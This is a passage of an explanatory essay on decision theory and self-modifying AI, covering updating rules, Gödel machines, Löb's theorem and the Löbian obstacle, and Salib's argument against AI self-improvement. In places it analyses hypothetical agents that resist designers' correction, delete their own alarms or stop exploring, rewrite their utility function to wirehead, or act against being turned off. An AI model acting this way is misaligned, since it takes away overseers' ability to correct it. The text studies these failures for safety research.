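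Yudkowsky denied that his justifications were circular in the forbidden sense. Suppose someone writes on a sheet of paper that everything on the sheet is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. Nothing connects the writing to any helium atom, so it could be right only by coincidence, whereas natural selection connects human brains to their surroundings. But he admitted that he had not yet formalized the difference between a reflective loop and circular logic, and said he was still working out his theory.

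The difference is hard to formalize because an anti-inductive reasoner can use the evolutionary argument to defend its own rule. Selection eliminated anti-inductive brains because they failed, so by anti-inductive standards such brains should now succeed. Yudkowsky raised the worry that most possible minds, if generated at random and left to settle into reflective coherence, would be wrong. He answered that natural selection, not chance, produced human minds. An AI gets its first learning rule from its designers, so whether it can give a similar answer depends on how they chose the rule.

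### Why a conditionalizer expects to do best

A theorem in Greaves and Wallace's *Justifying conditionalisation* (2006) makes part of this argument exact. They asked which updating rule an agent should choose if it wants accurate beliefs. An updating rule here is a plan, made before the evidence arrives, for which probabilities to adopt in response to each possible piece of evidence. To evaluate a rule, the agent works out, for each way the world might be, what evidence it would receive and how accurate the planned probabilities would be. It then averages these accuracies, weighted by its present probabilities.

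The measure of accuracy has to be *strictly proper*, which means that anyone who holds a set of probabilities expects that set to score better than any other. Squared error has this property, but unsquared distance does not. If the measure is strictly proper and some further conditions hold, conditionalization is the only rule that maximizes expected accuracy.

The proof is short. Let p be the agent's present probabilities, U(E) the probabilities that the plan prescribes after evidence E, and A(U(E), w) their accuracy if the world is w. The expected accuracy of the plan is

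Σ_E Σ_(w in E) p(w) A(U(E), w) = Σ_E p(E) Σ_(w in E) p(w | E) A(U(E), w).

The inner sum on the right is the expected accuracy of U(E) under the probabilities p(w | E). Because the measure is strictly proper, this sum is largest when U(E) is the conditional probability itself, so choosing the conditional probability for every E maximizes the total. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) uses a similar derivation to show that an agent that will act on its new probabilities expects at least as much utility from conditionalizing as from any other rule.

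Suppose a coin lands heads with a chance of either 0.8 or 0.2, and an AI considers the two equally likely. After one head, conditionalization raises the AI's probability that the chance is 0.8 from 0.5 to 0.8. The AI can compare this response with others by their expected squared error, which is 0.8(1 − q)² + 0.2q² if it announces a probability q.

| Response to one head | Probability that the chance is 0.8 | Expected squared error |
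|---|---|---|
| Conditionalize | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Ignore the toss | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Move the wrong way | 0.2 | 0.52 |

By symmetry, the figures are the same after a tail, so the AI can calculate them before the toss and decide to keep its rule.

An AI with an anti-inductive prior believes that the first toss of any coin misleads. It thinks a coin with a 0.8 chance of heads on later tosses has only a 0.2 chance of heads on the first. After one head, conditionalization lowers its probability for "the chance is 0.8" to 0.2. It calculates an expected squared error of 0.16 for this response, 0.25 for ignoring the toss, and 0.52 for the ordinary AI's response, so it endorses its own rule by the same reasoning as the ordinary AI.

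Schwarz, in *The subjective Bayesian answer to the problem of induction*, describes a similar standoff. Someone who starts out strongly expecting a hundred black ravens followed by a white one will be confident that the next raven is white after seeing a hundred black ones. This person breaks no rule of probability and conditionalizes correctly. Ordinary reasoners expect this person's beliefs to be wildly inaccurate, and the person may expect the same of theirs. Schwarz rejects, as inductive scepticism, the view that there is then no objective standard for who is right. Greaves and Wallace's theorem cannot settle the disagreement, because each side applies it to its own prior.

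### What counts as the evidence

The theorem also depends on how the agent describes its evidence. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, identifies two requirements. The propositions the agent might learn must be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, and the agent must be certain that whatever it learns is true.

Both conditions can fail. In one of her examples, someone who turns on a radio might learn that it is raining in Singapore, but it might also be raining there without the radio reporting it. Suppose an AI gives rain a probability of 1/2 and believes that the radio reports rain 80 per cent of the time when it is raining and never when it is dry. If the radio doesn't report rain, the AI has learned nothing directly about Singapore, so conditionalizing on what it has learned leaves the probability at 1/2. But silence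 is more likely when it is dry, so conditionalizing on the absence of a report lowers the probability to 1/6. By the AI's own probabilities, this reduces the expected squared error from 0.25 to about 0.14.

A faulty sensor's reports can be false, so they don't meet the requirement of certainty. If an AI thinks rain and no rain are equally likely, and its rain sensor is wrong one time in ten, conditionalizing on "it is raining" makes the AI certain of rain, while conditionalizing on "my sensor has reported rain" gives rain a probability of 0.9.

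Schoenfield proved that the rule with the highest expected accuracy in general is to respond to learning P by conditionalizing on the proposition that one has learned P. When her two conditions hold, this is equivalent to conditionalizing on P. An AI that conditionalizes on the contents of its messages can therefore discover, by its own standards, that it should switch to conditionalizing on having received them. However, the new rule requires an agent that learns P to be certain that it did, which is a demanding requirement for a machine with unreliable memory.

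Schoenfield also points out that Greaves and Wallace's main result allows for measures that are not strictly proper, but for those it supports a rule weaker than conditionalization. With unsquared distance, which rewards exaggeration, the result implies that the AI with the coin should work out the conditional probabilities and then adopt whatever beliefs are expected to score best under them, which here means certainty. Greaves and Wallace call this *quasi-conditionalization*.

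### When an agent expects to gain from a different rule

A conditionalizer can still have reason to revise its code, because the theorem leaves out the resources that calculation uses, such as time. Suppose the AI with the coin needs an hour to compute the exact update, but its answer is due in a minute. Without the update, it would have to answer 0.5, with an expected squared error of 0.25. An approximate method that returned 0.7 in time after a head would have an expected squared error of 0.17, only 0.01 more than the exact answer. The AI should install the approximation, and it can conclude this from its present beliefs.

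In a realistic case, the AI would not know the exact answer, so it could not measure the approximation's error directly. It could test the approximation on problems small enough to solve exactly and assume that the approximation would do about as well on larger ones. That assumption is itself an induction about a learning rule, and it may be false.

Memory is also limited. A reasoner who expects to see 1,000 ravens, each black or white, faces 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10³⁰¹. Schwarz notes that nobody could store a separate probability for each, but a reasoner who treats the order as irrelevant needs to store very little. He thinks this may help explain why people expect the future to resemble the past. It does not justify the expectation, because treating order as irrelevant would save just as much memory for an artificial colour such as "black if among the first hundred ravens,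 white if later".

An AI may also gain by considering a hypothesis it had not thought of. Suppose the coin is fair, and 100 tosses produce 52 heads and 48 tails. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 over 0.2 by 4, and each tail divides them by 4, so the four extra heads bring the odds to 4⁴, or 256 to 1. An AI that considers only these two chances is almost certain that the coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, although it has seen heads on only 52 per cent of tosses.

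If its designer has reserved a probability of 0.01 for possibilities the AI has yet to formulate, the AI can give that probability to the fair coin once it thinks of it, which makes the odds in the coin's favour about six million to one. Conditionalization alone could not have done this, because a reserve labelled "something else" gives the data no particular probability. The AI must also be careful about which hypotheses it adds after seeing the data. A hypothesis that predicts exactly those 100 tosses fits them 2¹⁰⁰ times as well as the fair coin does, so an AI that judged new hypotheses only by fit would always choose one that repeated its records.

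An agent can also expect conditionalization to do worse than another rule if someone else responds to the agent's choice of rule. For example, a machine might read the AI's code before choosing which of the two biased coins to toss. If the code conditionalizes, the machine chooses at random. If the code makes the AI certain that the chance is 0.8 whatever happens, the machine always uses the 0.8 coin. The AI knows this, so it expects a squared error of 0.16 if it keeps conditionalizing and 0 if it rewrites itself to be certain of 0.8.

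The theorem's proof does not cover this case because it assumes that the agent's choice of rule does not affect the probability of any possible world, and in the example it does. The AI would become more accurate about this coin, but only by giving up its ability to learn about it. According to Konek and Levinstein's *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, Greaves and others later challenged the whole programme of deriving rules of belief from the pursuit of accuracy.

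In all these cases the agent can work out that a change would help, but it cannot do so if it has considered the true hypothesis and given it a probability of zero. Suppose the AI had thought of fair coins and ruled them out. After the 52 heads and 48 tails, it would still be almost certain that the chance of heads is 0.8. A coin like that would give so few heads less than once in a billion runs, but the AI would have to put the result down to bad luck because it would have no other hypothesis for the evidence to support.

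A designer might add an alarm that makes the AI reconsider its list of hypotheses whenever its observations are this improbable. But before the tosses begin, the AI is certain that one of its two hypotheses is true. It expects that the alarm will almost never go off, and that if it does, the AI will replace a true belief with a false one. If the AI could edit its own code, it would calculate that it was slightly better off without the alarm and delete it, even though no other component could have revealed its mistake.

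### Flaws that survive self-improvement

Yudkowsky calls a property like this a *reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, which Arbital's article of that name defines as a way self-modifying AIs can differ while each wants to remain as it is. The standard example is an agent's goals. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he foresees that he would then kill people and he does not want that now. An AI that wants only to make paperclips would likewise refuse to become one that wants something else.

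For a designer, the important difference is between flaws that a self-improving AI will probably repair and flaws that it will keep. An AI that plays poker badly, or crashes when it sees a picture of a dolphin, has a reason to fix the problem because it interferes with what the AI is trying to do. A flawed prior is different because a Bayesian agent that builds a copy of itself wants the copy to have the same prior, or that prior updated on the evidence so far.

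Evidence can still correct beliefs that come from a bad prior. The loss bound for mixtures implies that if an AI gives the true hypothesis a probability of one in a million, its total log loss is at most about 20 bits higher than if it had predicted with that hypothesis from the start. The AI never needs to regard its original prior as a mistake. But an AI sometimes has to act before it has any evidence.

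Arbital's example is *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger asks for a small payment and promises an astronomically large benefit. If an AI gives the promise a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and the stranger offers to save 10³⁰ lives, the expected benefit is 10¹⁰ lives, so the AI pays. Most people would say the AI's prior makes such promises too probable. But the AI calculates that a successor that refused to pay would do worse, so greater intelligence would not necessarily remove the flaw.

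One commenter on the article agreed that these flaws do not fix themselves but suggested a way to avoid choosing the right prior in advance. Designers could build an AI that defers to human judgement, or to what people would judge after reflection. The AI would use its first prior only until it had worked out which one people would endorse. Designers need ways to make an AI defer to human values anyway, and the commenter expected the same techniques to work for priors.

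Another participant doubted that this removes the problem. If the designer has never heard of Pascal's mugging, the AI might learn a compact model of what people approve of that fits all its training data but still leads it to pay the mugger. The first participant replied that the proposal did not depend on superintelligence and looked just as good for existing machine-learning systems.

Deferring to people would let an AI replace a prior it would otherwise keep, but the AI still needs some learning rule to find out what they endorse. An anti-inductive AI that had seen people approve of induction a thousand times would expect them to reject it the next time. An AI's first prior therefore has to be good enough for it to learn from the people who are supposed to correct it.

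### Three ways to value a self-modification

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when an agent that can rewrite itself at any time will do so harmlessly. In their model, an agent follows a *policy*, a rule that picks an action based on everything that has happened so far. In each round, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the policy that will make the next choice. A *utility function* gives each round a value between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later rounds by a factor γ per round. If γ is 0.99, the agent's total discounted value is at most 1/(1 − γ), or 100.

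Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification here, because Everitt and colleagues treat a standard learning algorithm as one fixed policy covering every history.

They compare three kinds of agent, which differ in how they evaluate the future:

| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to choose its later actions | Attitude to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
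| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Its present policy, or the new one | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present one | Whatever policy it installs | Avoids harmful changes |

Suppose the agent's task is to win at chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it type a command that sets its utility function to 1 in every situation. The hedonistic agent types the command because it judges the future by the utility function it will have then, which will equal 1 whether or not it wins. The ignorant agent does not take into account that a modification would change its later moves. It has no reason either to type the command or to avoid it, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent leaves its utility function alone because it foresees that it would win fewer games if any result satisfied it.

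Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later installs will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. An optimal policy would never install a policy that acts worse after some possible observation, because that would lower the expected total utility, and the same argument applies at each later step. The agent may still replace its code with a faster version that behaves in essentially the same way. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy leaves itself unchanged, whereas this theorem applies to every optimal policy.

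But the agent uses its own beliefs to calculate what is optimal, and in this model it cannot change how it forms them. An anti-inductive agent can be realistic in the required sense and satisfy the theorem. Its modifications will then be harmless according to its own forecasts, but those forecasts may be very inaccurate. The model also assumes that the agent's modifications do not affect what it observes, which excludes the machine that reads an AI's code before choosing a coin.

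Everitt and colleagues recognise that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct it if they gave it the wrong utility function. Designers also often make an agent try actions that look inferior, so that it can discover whether its model of the world is wrong. These experiments usually lower the utility the agent expects, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring. Like the AI that deletes its alarm, it would then lose a way of finding out that its beliefs were false.

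### Small errors over many rounds

No real agent optimizes perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens to the 2016 result when the agent makes small mistakes. They first considered an agent whose choices have an expected value within ε of the best available. If it can modify itself, then after t rounds it may be losing as much as

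min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

of the value still available from that point. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the initial loss is at most a thousandth of the maximum of 100. The bound then doubles about every 69 rounds, and after about 690 rounds it permits the agent to lose everything.

The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. A loss of 50 that begins 619 rounds from now counts as about 0.1 today, so an agent with a tolerance of 0.1 may install a successor that will start behaving very badly then. Heavier discounting makes this happen sooner. With γ = 0.9 and the same proportional error at the start, the bound reaches the maximum after about 67 rounds.

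Tětek and colleagues contrast this with an agent that cannot modify itself and stays within ε of the best choice in every situation. Their bound describes the worst case, and they do not claim that every self-modifying agent will deteriorate this way. Measured from the first round, the total discounted loss is still at most ε. The later loss matters to people who care about the distant future and chose a discount factor only to make the agent's calculations manageable.

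An agent that optimizes perfectly but has inaccurate beliefs does not deteriorate like this. It never installs a successor that looks worse by those beliefs, so the successors keep the original error without adding to it. Suppose the agent's probabilities for the next observation are always within ε of the correct ones. Its loss is then at most

2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

This limit stays the same however long the agent runs, and Tětek and colleagues conclude that self-modification seems less dangerous for such agents. The limits for errors in the utility function or the discount factor also do not grow with time.

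A limit that doesn't grow can still be very large. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 in the agent's probabilities allows a loss of up to 18 out of 100, and an error of 0.01 allows 99.5. Tětek and colleagues show that the true worst case is at least half what the formula gives. The AI that had ruled out fair coins was wrong by about 0.3 on its next forecast. For an error of that size, the formula gives more than the agent could lose, so it guarantees nothing.

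Tětek and colleagues doubt that an agent in their model would modify itself more carefully if it knew how large its mistakes could be, because its reasoning about its own errors could be wrong by the same margin as its other decisions.

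## Changing the rule only on proof: Gödel machines and Löb's theorem, from 2003

An optimistic estimate could not mislead an agent that changed its code only after proving, from true axioms, that the change would help. Schmidhuber (2003) designed such an agent in *Gödel Machines* and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how a formal system can make statements about itself. A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its program, including the part that searches for proofs.

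### The parts of the machine

A Gödel machine begins with two programs that share its computing time. One acts in the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, the proof searcher, looks for improvements to both programs.

The searcher's proofs start from axioms that the designer writes into the initial code. Hardware axioms describe how the computer's memory changes from one cycle to the next. Other axioms describe the initial program, which is possible because a program can contain a routine that prints the whole program. Others cover arithmetic, probability, the resources that computing and acting use, and the utility the machine should maximize, such as the expected sum of its rewards over the rest of its life. Environment axioms limit how the world may respond to the machine. They might state that the inputs come from an unknown probability distribution in a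 given set. This set is a hypothesis class, so the environment axioms contain much of what a Bayesian agent would have in its prior.

The searcher runs short programs that write proofs, dividing its time among them with a version of Levin's search procedure. These programs can extend a proof only through a few built-in instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, so they cannot insert an invalid step. One instruction copies part of the machine's memory into the proof as a timestamped fact. This lets the machine use its observations and find out what a program does by running it.

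The same short programs also propose replacement code. The machine installs a replacement when it has proved a *target theorem*, which has the form

u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t),

where u is the expected utility from then on. The time t matters because checking the proof and making the switch are not instantaneous. If t is too close when the machine finds the proof, it does not switch.

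Schmidhuber gives examples of what a machine might prove. A robot whose fridge is empty at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close, may prove that it should set off now, before working out the best route. In a world where the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever, the machine may delete its proof searcher as a waste of time.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

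The right-hand side of the target theorem covers everything the machine would do if it did not switch, including adopting any better replacement it would find later. Suppose one replacement is worth 110 units of reward and would end the search, while another minute of searching would find one worth 130. Not switching is then worth about 130, so the target theorem for the first replacement is false.

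Schmidhuber's optimality theorem generalizes this. If the axioms are consistent, any change the machine makes has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. Because u covers the machine's whole future, a proof that one change is useful also accounts for the later changes it makes possible. Schmidhuber therefore says all the meta-levels collapse into one. Skyrms needed a separate rule for each level, but a Gödel machine uses one proof system to judge changes to its predictions, its way of learning and its way of changing itself.

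However, consistent axioms can still be false. A machine whose axioms misdescribe the world can prove that a harmful change will help. The theorem's comparison then holds only in the world the axioms describe.

The machine also misses every improvement whose value it cannot prove. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, if a computer can list them, leaves some truths unprovable. A real machine also has limited time to search for proofs. Schmidhuber notes that in some environments the machine never proves any target theorem and so runs its initial program forever. He replies that where no proof of an improvement exists, people cannot do much either. But people often adopt a new learning algorithm because it did well in tests, without proof that it will keep doing well. A Gödel machine could do the same only if its axioms let it prove that adopting an algorithm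 that did well in those tests would raise expected utility.

A Gödel machine uses its initial axioms and utility function to judge every change, including changes to the axioms and utility function themselves. It may adopt a new utility function only if it can prove that the switch scores better under the old one. It may also add to its axioms or replace them, for example with theorems it has derived from them that shorten later proofs. But if its axioms about the environment rule out fair coins, it cannot prove that considering a fair coin would improve its predictions, whatever tosses it observes.

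An observation that contradicts the axioms is more dangerous. Suppose an axiom states that an urn began with exactly ten red balls, and the machine records an eleventh. Its facts and axioms are now inconsistent, and in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so the machine could prove a target theorem for any replacement. The Bayesian who was certain of the urn's contents, by contrast, only lacked a forecast. Schmidhuber notes that probabilistic axioms can avoid such contradictions, since an event can fail to happen without refuting the claim that it was likely.

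### Löb's theorem

Many replacements will also act on proofs. To judge one, the machine must reason about what that replacement will prove, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs.

Let T be a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic. Write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ", and □φ for the statement, expressed in the language of T, that T proves φ. Anyone who trusts T accepts □φ → φ for every φ: if T proves something, it is true. Löb showed that T itself can prove □φ → φ only when it can already prove φ. In symbols,

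if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence ψ, which T proves equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists. Assume that T ⊢ □φ → φ.

1. If T proves ψ, then T also proves that it proves ψ. From these two facts and the meaning of ψ, T proves φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T ⊢ □ψ → □φ.
2. Together with the assumption, this gives T ⊢ □ψ → φ.
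3. The statement □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T ⊢ ψ.
4. T can check its own proof of ψ, so T ⊢ □ψ.
5. Steps 2 and 4 give T ⊢ φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where φ is "0 = 1". Then □φ → φ means that T never proves 0 = 1, and so is consistent. If T could prove this, it could also prove 0 = 1.

### Why the agent cannot approve a successor like itself

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what Löb's theorem means for self-modification in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A *tiling agent* will approve the construction of agents very similar to itself, so its design repeats like tiles. They consider an agent with a goal G that takes an action only if it can prove that the action leads to G.

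Suppose the agent controls a rover, and G is reaching a charging station. It is considering whether to hand control to a successor with a faster planner. The successor will look at the ground ahead, choose a route b, and take it only if T proves that b leads to the station. By reading the successor's code, the present agent can prove

if the successor takes b, then □(b → G).

Before it can approve the successor, it has to prove

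if the successor takes b, then G.

The missing step is □(b → G) → (b → G), and the agent needs it for every route the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this step for a given route only if T already proves that the route leads to the station. To cover every route, T would have to prove that even a route over a cliff leads there. The agent therefore cannot approve the successor on the grounds that it acts only on proofs in T, even though the agent follows the same rule. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle*.

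An agent that knew which route the successor would choose could check that route itself. The obstacle arises when the agent cannot predict the choice because the successor will have newer information or is better at planning.

Using expected utility doesn't remove the obstacle. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) consider an agent with a safe fallback policy, such as doing nothing. An untrusted component, the suggester, proposes other actions, and the agent takes one only if it comes with a valid proof in T that its expected utility is at least that of the fallback. People who trust T can see that this agent will do at least as well as its fallback policy.

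The agent cannot use that argument to approve a successor of the same design, because the argument assumes that whatever T proves is true. If a designer adds this assumption to T as an axiom, Löb's theorem implies that the enlarged T proves every action is at least as good as the fallback, so the suggester could obtain a proof for any action it suggested.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines have the same problem. A Gödel machine that does not switch to a replacement remains a Gödel machine, and it may be unable to prove that switching is better. It cannot prove that a replacement using the same proof system is reliable. It also cannot prove that its present system is consistent, and an inconsistent system might prove a target theorem for any program, so it could happen to choose the best one.

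This doesn't contradict Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, which applies only to changes that the machine manages to prove useful. The argument suggests there may be few of these, but some remain. For example, if pulling a lever gives the highest possible reward in every cycle, the machine can prove that any delay loses reward, whatever its later versions might prove.

### The button that nobody presses

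The obstacle also prevents a serious mistake. Suppose an agent wants a button to be pressed eventually and does not care when. At each step it can press the button, or do nothing and face the same choice again with the same code. Fallenstein and Soares show that an agent that trusted its successors would reason that if it waits, its successor will either press the button at the next step or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent may wait. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the button is never pressed. They call this the *procrastination paradox*.

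An agent using ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot complete this argument because it cannot assume that its successor's proofs are correct, so it presses the button instead. Any solution to the Löbian obstacle must therefore let the agent trust its successors without letting it put off pressing the button forever.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* traced the error to a missing base case. Each agent leaves the button for the next to press, but nothing guarantees that any agent eventually presses it. If the chain of agents is finite and the last one knows it is last, that agent will press the button, and the earlier ones are right to trust it.

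### Partial remedies

The simplest remedy in the 2013 draft makes the chain of successors finite. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axioms that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. The agent that uses T₇ may put off pressing the button, but after at most seven delays an agent that uses T₀ will press it.

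As Fallenstein and Soares point out, such an agent can rewrite itself only seven times in this way, and each successor reasons in a weaker system than the one before. Starting with more levels only delays when they run out. An agent that began with a million levels and rewrote itself once a second would use them all in under twelve days.

Another construction in the draft, *parametric polymorphism* (named after a programming technique), replaces the number of remaining levels with an unspecified number κ. Roughly, if a successor proves a statement about κ, its builder may accept the same statement about κ − 1. The agents can then all use the same code, because none has to store a particular level. But each must reason as if its trust extended through only a finite number of later levels, without knowing how many.

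One could also try an infinite sequence of systems, each of which proves that the next one is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if all the systems in such a sequence include ordinary arithmetic, they have only *nonstandard models*. This means that what they prove cannot all be true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, although it may be true of a larger structure that includes infinitely large "numbers". Such a system could prove that someone presses the button at some step, even though nobody presses it at any ordinary step. The system need not contradict itself, but an agent that relied on it might wait forever.

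Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound systems that avoids this result by limiting what each system trusts. Each trusts the next only about statements of the form "for every time t, X holds at t", where a computer can check X for any given t. "The rover never drives off a cliff" can take this form, but "Someone eventually presses the button" cannot, because no finite amount of checking could refute it. An agent can therefore keep approving successors for safety indefinitely, without accepting on a successor's assertion alone that someone will press the button.

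Fallenstein and Soares extend this to goals with discounted utility. If each step's utility is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, everything after the first 50 steps can add at most about 0.05 to a maximum total of 10. Comparing two infinite totals therefore reduces to a set of comparisons over finite periods, which have the required form if a computer can calculate the utilities.

Discounting also gives the agent a reason to hurry. If the agent gets a utility of 1 for every step from the moment it presses the button, then with a discount factor of 0.99, pressing now is worth 100 and pressing one step later is worth 99. A sound system therefore cannot prove that waiting is just as good. But discounting changes the agent's goal. In the Alignment Forum discussion, a participant who suggested this kind of remedy asked whether a wonderful civilization that died out could, if it lasted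 long enough, be almost as good as one that lasted forever. For people who think it couldn't, a discounted agent has the wrong utility function.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

The mathematician Paul Christiano, with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz, tried to weaken the obstacle by replacing proof with probability in a 2013 draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. Since Tarski's theorem rules out a full definition of truth, the draft asks for less. It assigns a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ, including sentences about P itself, and requires that for all rational numbers a and b,

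if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

If the system gives a sentence a probability of 0.7, for example, it must be certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71. The draft proves that some assignment of probabilities satisfies this condition.

A version of the liar paradox shows how the condition avoids contradiction. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) is less than 1/2". If P(G) were less than 1/2, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact, and therefore to G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were more than 1/2, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact, so P(G) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) must be exactly 1/2. The system then assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and likewise for any narrower interval around 1/2. But it assigns probability 1/2 to the false statement that P(G) is below 1/2, because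 that statement is equivalent to G. The system can therefore be certain of its own probabilities to within any margin of error, but not always of their exact values.

One drawback is that no computer can calculate probabilities like these. (Logical inductors, which came later, are computable and can approximately trust their own later probabilities.) Fallenstein and Soares also report that the procrastination paradox applies to Christiano's system in almost the same form as to systems based on proof. The Alignment Forum post derives a similar failure for *reflective oracles*, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device. An oracle can consistently give a probability of 1 to the button eventually being pressed even though no agent ever presses it.

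### Changes that a fixed checker can approve

The obstacle from Löb's theorem arises when an agent must vouch for its successor's later proofs. A system can avoid this by checking each change separately and leaving the checker unchanged. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a working example with interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. A user program can propose a change to the interpreter that runs it, but must supply a proof that the change is a *conservative extension*, meaning roughly that it adds new behaviour without altering existing results. A small proof checker accepts or rejects the change.

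In one demonstration, the checker accepts a change that makes the interpreter evaluate a list of numbers by multiplying them, so that (2 3 4) gives 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result. The program can also change the policy for accepting changes at one level, but only through a checkpoint at the level above. Amin suggests that large language models could propose such changes together with their proofs, because nobody has to trust the proposer if the checker is reliable.

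A new learning rule would usually fail this test because it gives different forecasts from the same data. But other provable policies would allow some new rules. Suppose an agent replaces its present rule with a mixture that gives the present rule and a new rule a weight of 1/2 each. By the loss bound for mixtures, the mixture's total log loss will never exceed the present rule's by more than 1 bit. The agent can prove this without assuming anything about the environment or trusting its successor's later proofs, though it can't prove from this bound that the new rule will help.

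### Successors that the agent cannot predict

*Vingean Reflection* (2015), a report by Fallenstein and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, introduced a broader research programme based on the Löbian obstacle. The name refers to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had remarked that it is hard to write about characters more intelligent than their author.

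The *Vingean principle* is that an agent must reason abstractly about a smarter successor, because if it could predict the successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart. For instance, someone who could predict every move of a chess program could play as well as the program. We can still expect the program to win because we know its goal and how well it plays. *Vingean reflection* is an agent's reasoning of this kind about its own future versions, and the report examines how to make it reliable.

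According to MIRI's summary, the usual model of a rational agent, which maximizes expected utility, violates this principle. In the textbook version, the agent works out what its successor would do in every situation and how well that would turn out. An agent with enough computing power to do that would not need a cleverer successor. The rover example satisfies the principle, because the first agent knows the successor's standard for choosing a route without knowing the route. This is why Fallenstein and Soares studied proofs, although they thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on them.

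### Does anyone need to solve this?

Although Christiano worked on the probabilistic version, he has argued that stable self-improvement does not need its own solution. On this view, deciding whether to install new code is one of many difficult decisions a capable AI will face, and an AI that makes the others well can use the same abilities to make this one. Yudkowsky had similarly suggested that a correctly built AI might need no special procedure for examining itself.

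That is plausible for an AI whose goals and learning rule are already good. It helps less with an AI that has a flawed prior, because the AI will use that prior to judge the new code. A theory of how to approve a successor would not correct the prior either, so this problem is no particular reason to research the Löbian obstacle. Self-modification also differs from most decisions because a mistake can damage the AI's ability to notice later mistakes.

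The obstacle concerns a system that has to decide for itself, by proof, whether a proposed successor is reliable. Ordinary machine learning is not a counterexample, even if it counts as self-modification and works without proving anything, because the network does not have to approve its updates. People choose the procedure that makes them and judge the result.

One reader in the Alignment Forum discussion found it hard to take the button paradox seriously because so many methods of reasoning fail on infinite problems, and asked whether endless deferral could lead to bad actions in any real, finite setting. Soares's answer, according to the same reader, is that people can see at once that the agent should press the button, even if time is infinite, so a formal system that gets this wrong has failed to capture something about good reasoning. On this view, until researchers know what that is,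 they have less reason to be confident in an AI that reasons in a similar way.

Fallenstein and Soares give two further reasons for studying proofs. First, they expect a self-improving AI to use formal logic when it needs to be very sure of some property of its next version, because logic suits questions about source code, though it is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. Second, they expect similar problems to arise without proofs, as happened with Christiano's probabilities. The procrastination paradox supports the second reason better than the Löbian obstacle does, because it requires only an agent that trusts its successors too much. Neither result shows that an AI satisfied with 99 per cent confidence in its successor would have such problems.

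### An AI that declines to improve itself

The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that even an AI that could approve a successor might not want one. He says a more capable system would threaten the AI that built it for the same reasons it would threaten people. It might have different goals, and it would probably seek resources and resist anyone who tried to turn it off. Salib is responding to people who worry about AI, who often assume that an AI would improve itself whenever it could because greater ability helps with almost any goal.

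Salib's example is an AI that makes paper clips and builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The steel collector starts to dismantle the first AI's hardware, and destroys the first AI when it tries to intervene. Giving the new AI an exact copy of the first AI's goal may not prevent conflict. If the goal counts only the clips an AI makes itself, each AI will count only its own clips, and the two will compete for metal. Salib argues that the problem persists in various forms even when an AI improves itself by editing its own code.

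Salib says that whether an AI would refuse depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger from a misaligned successor, and aligning a successor with its own goals. He thinks the safer orders are much more likely. He expects AIs of roughly human ability to recognise the danger before they can remove it, and so to prefer a pause in development. Competition might push them to continue anyway, as it may be pushing people, but he cites work in algorithmic game theory which suggests that AIs could cooperate more easily than people do.

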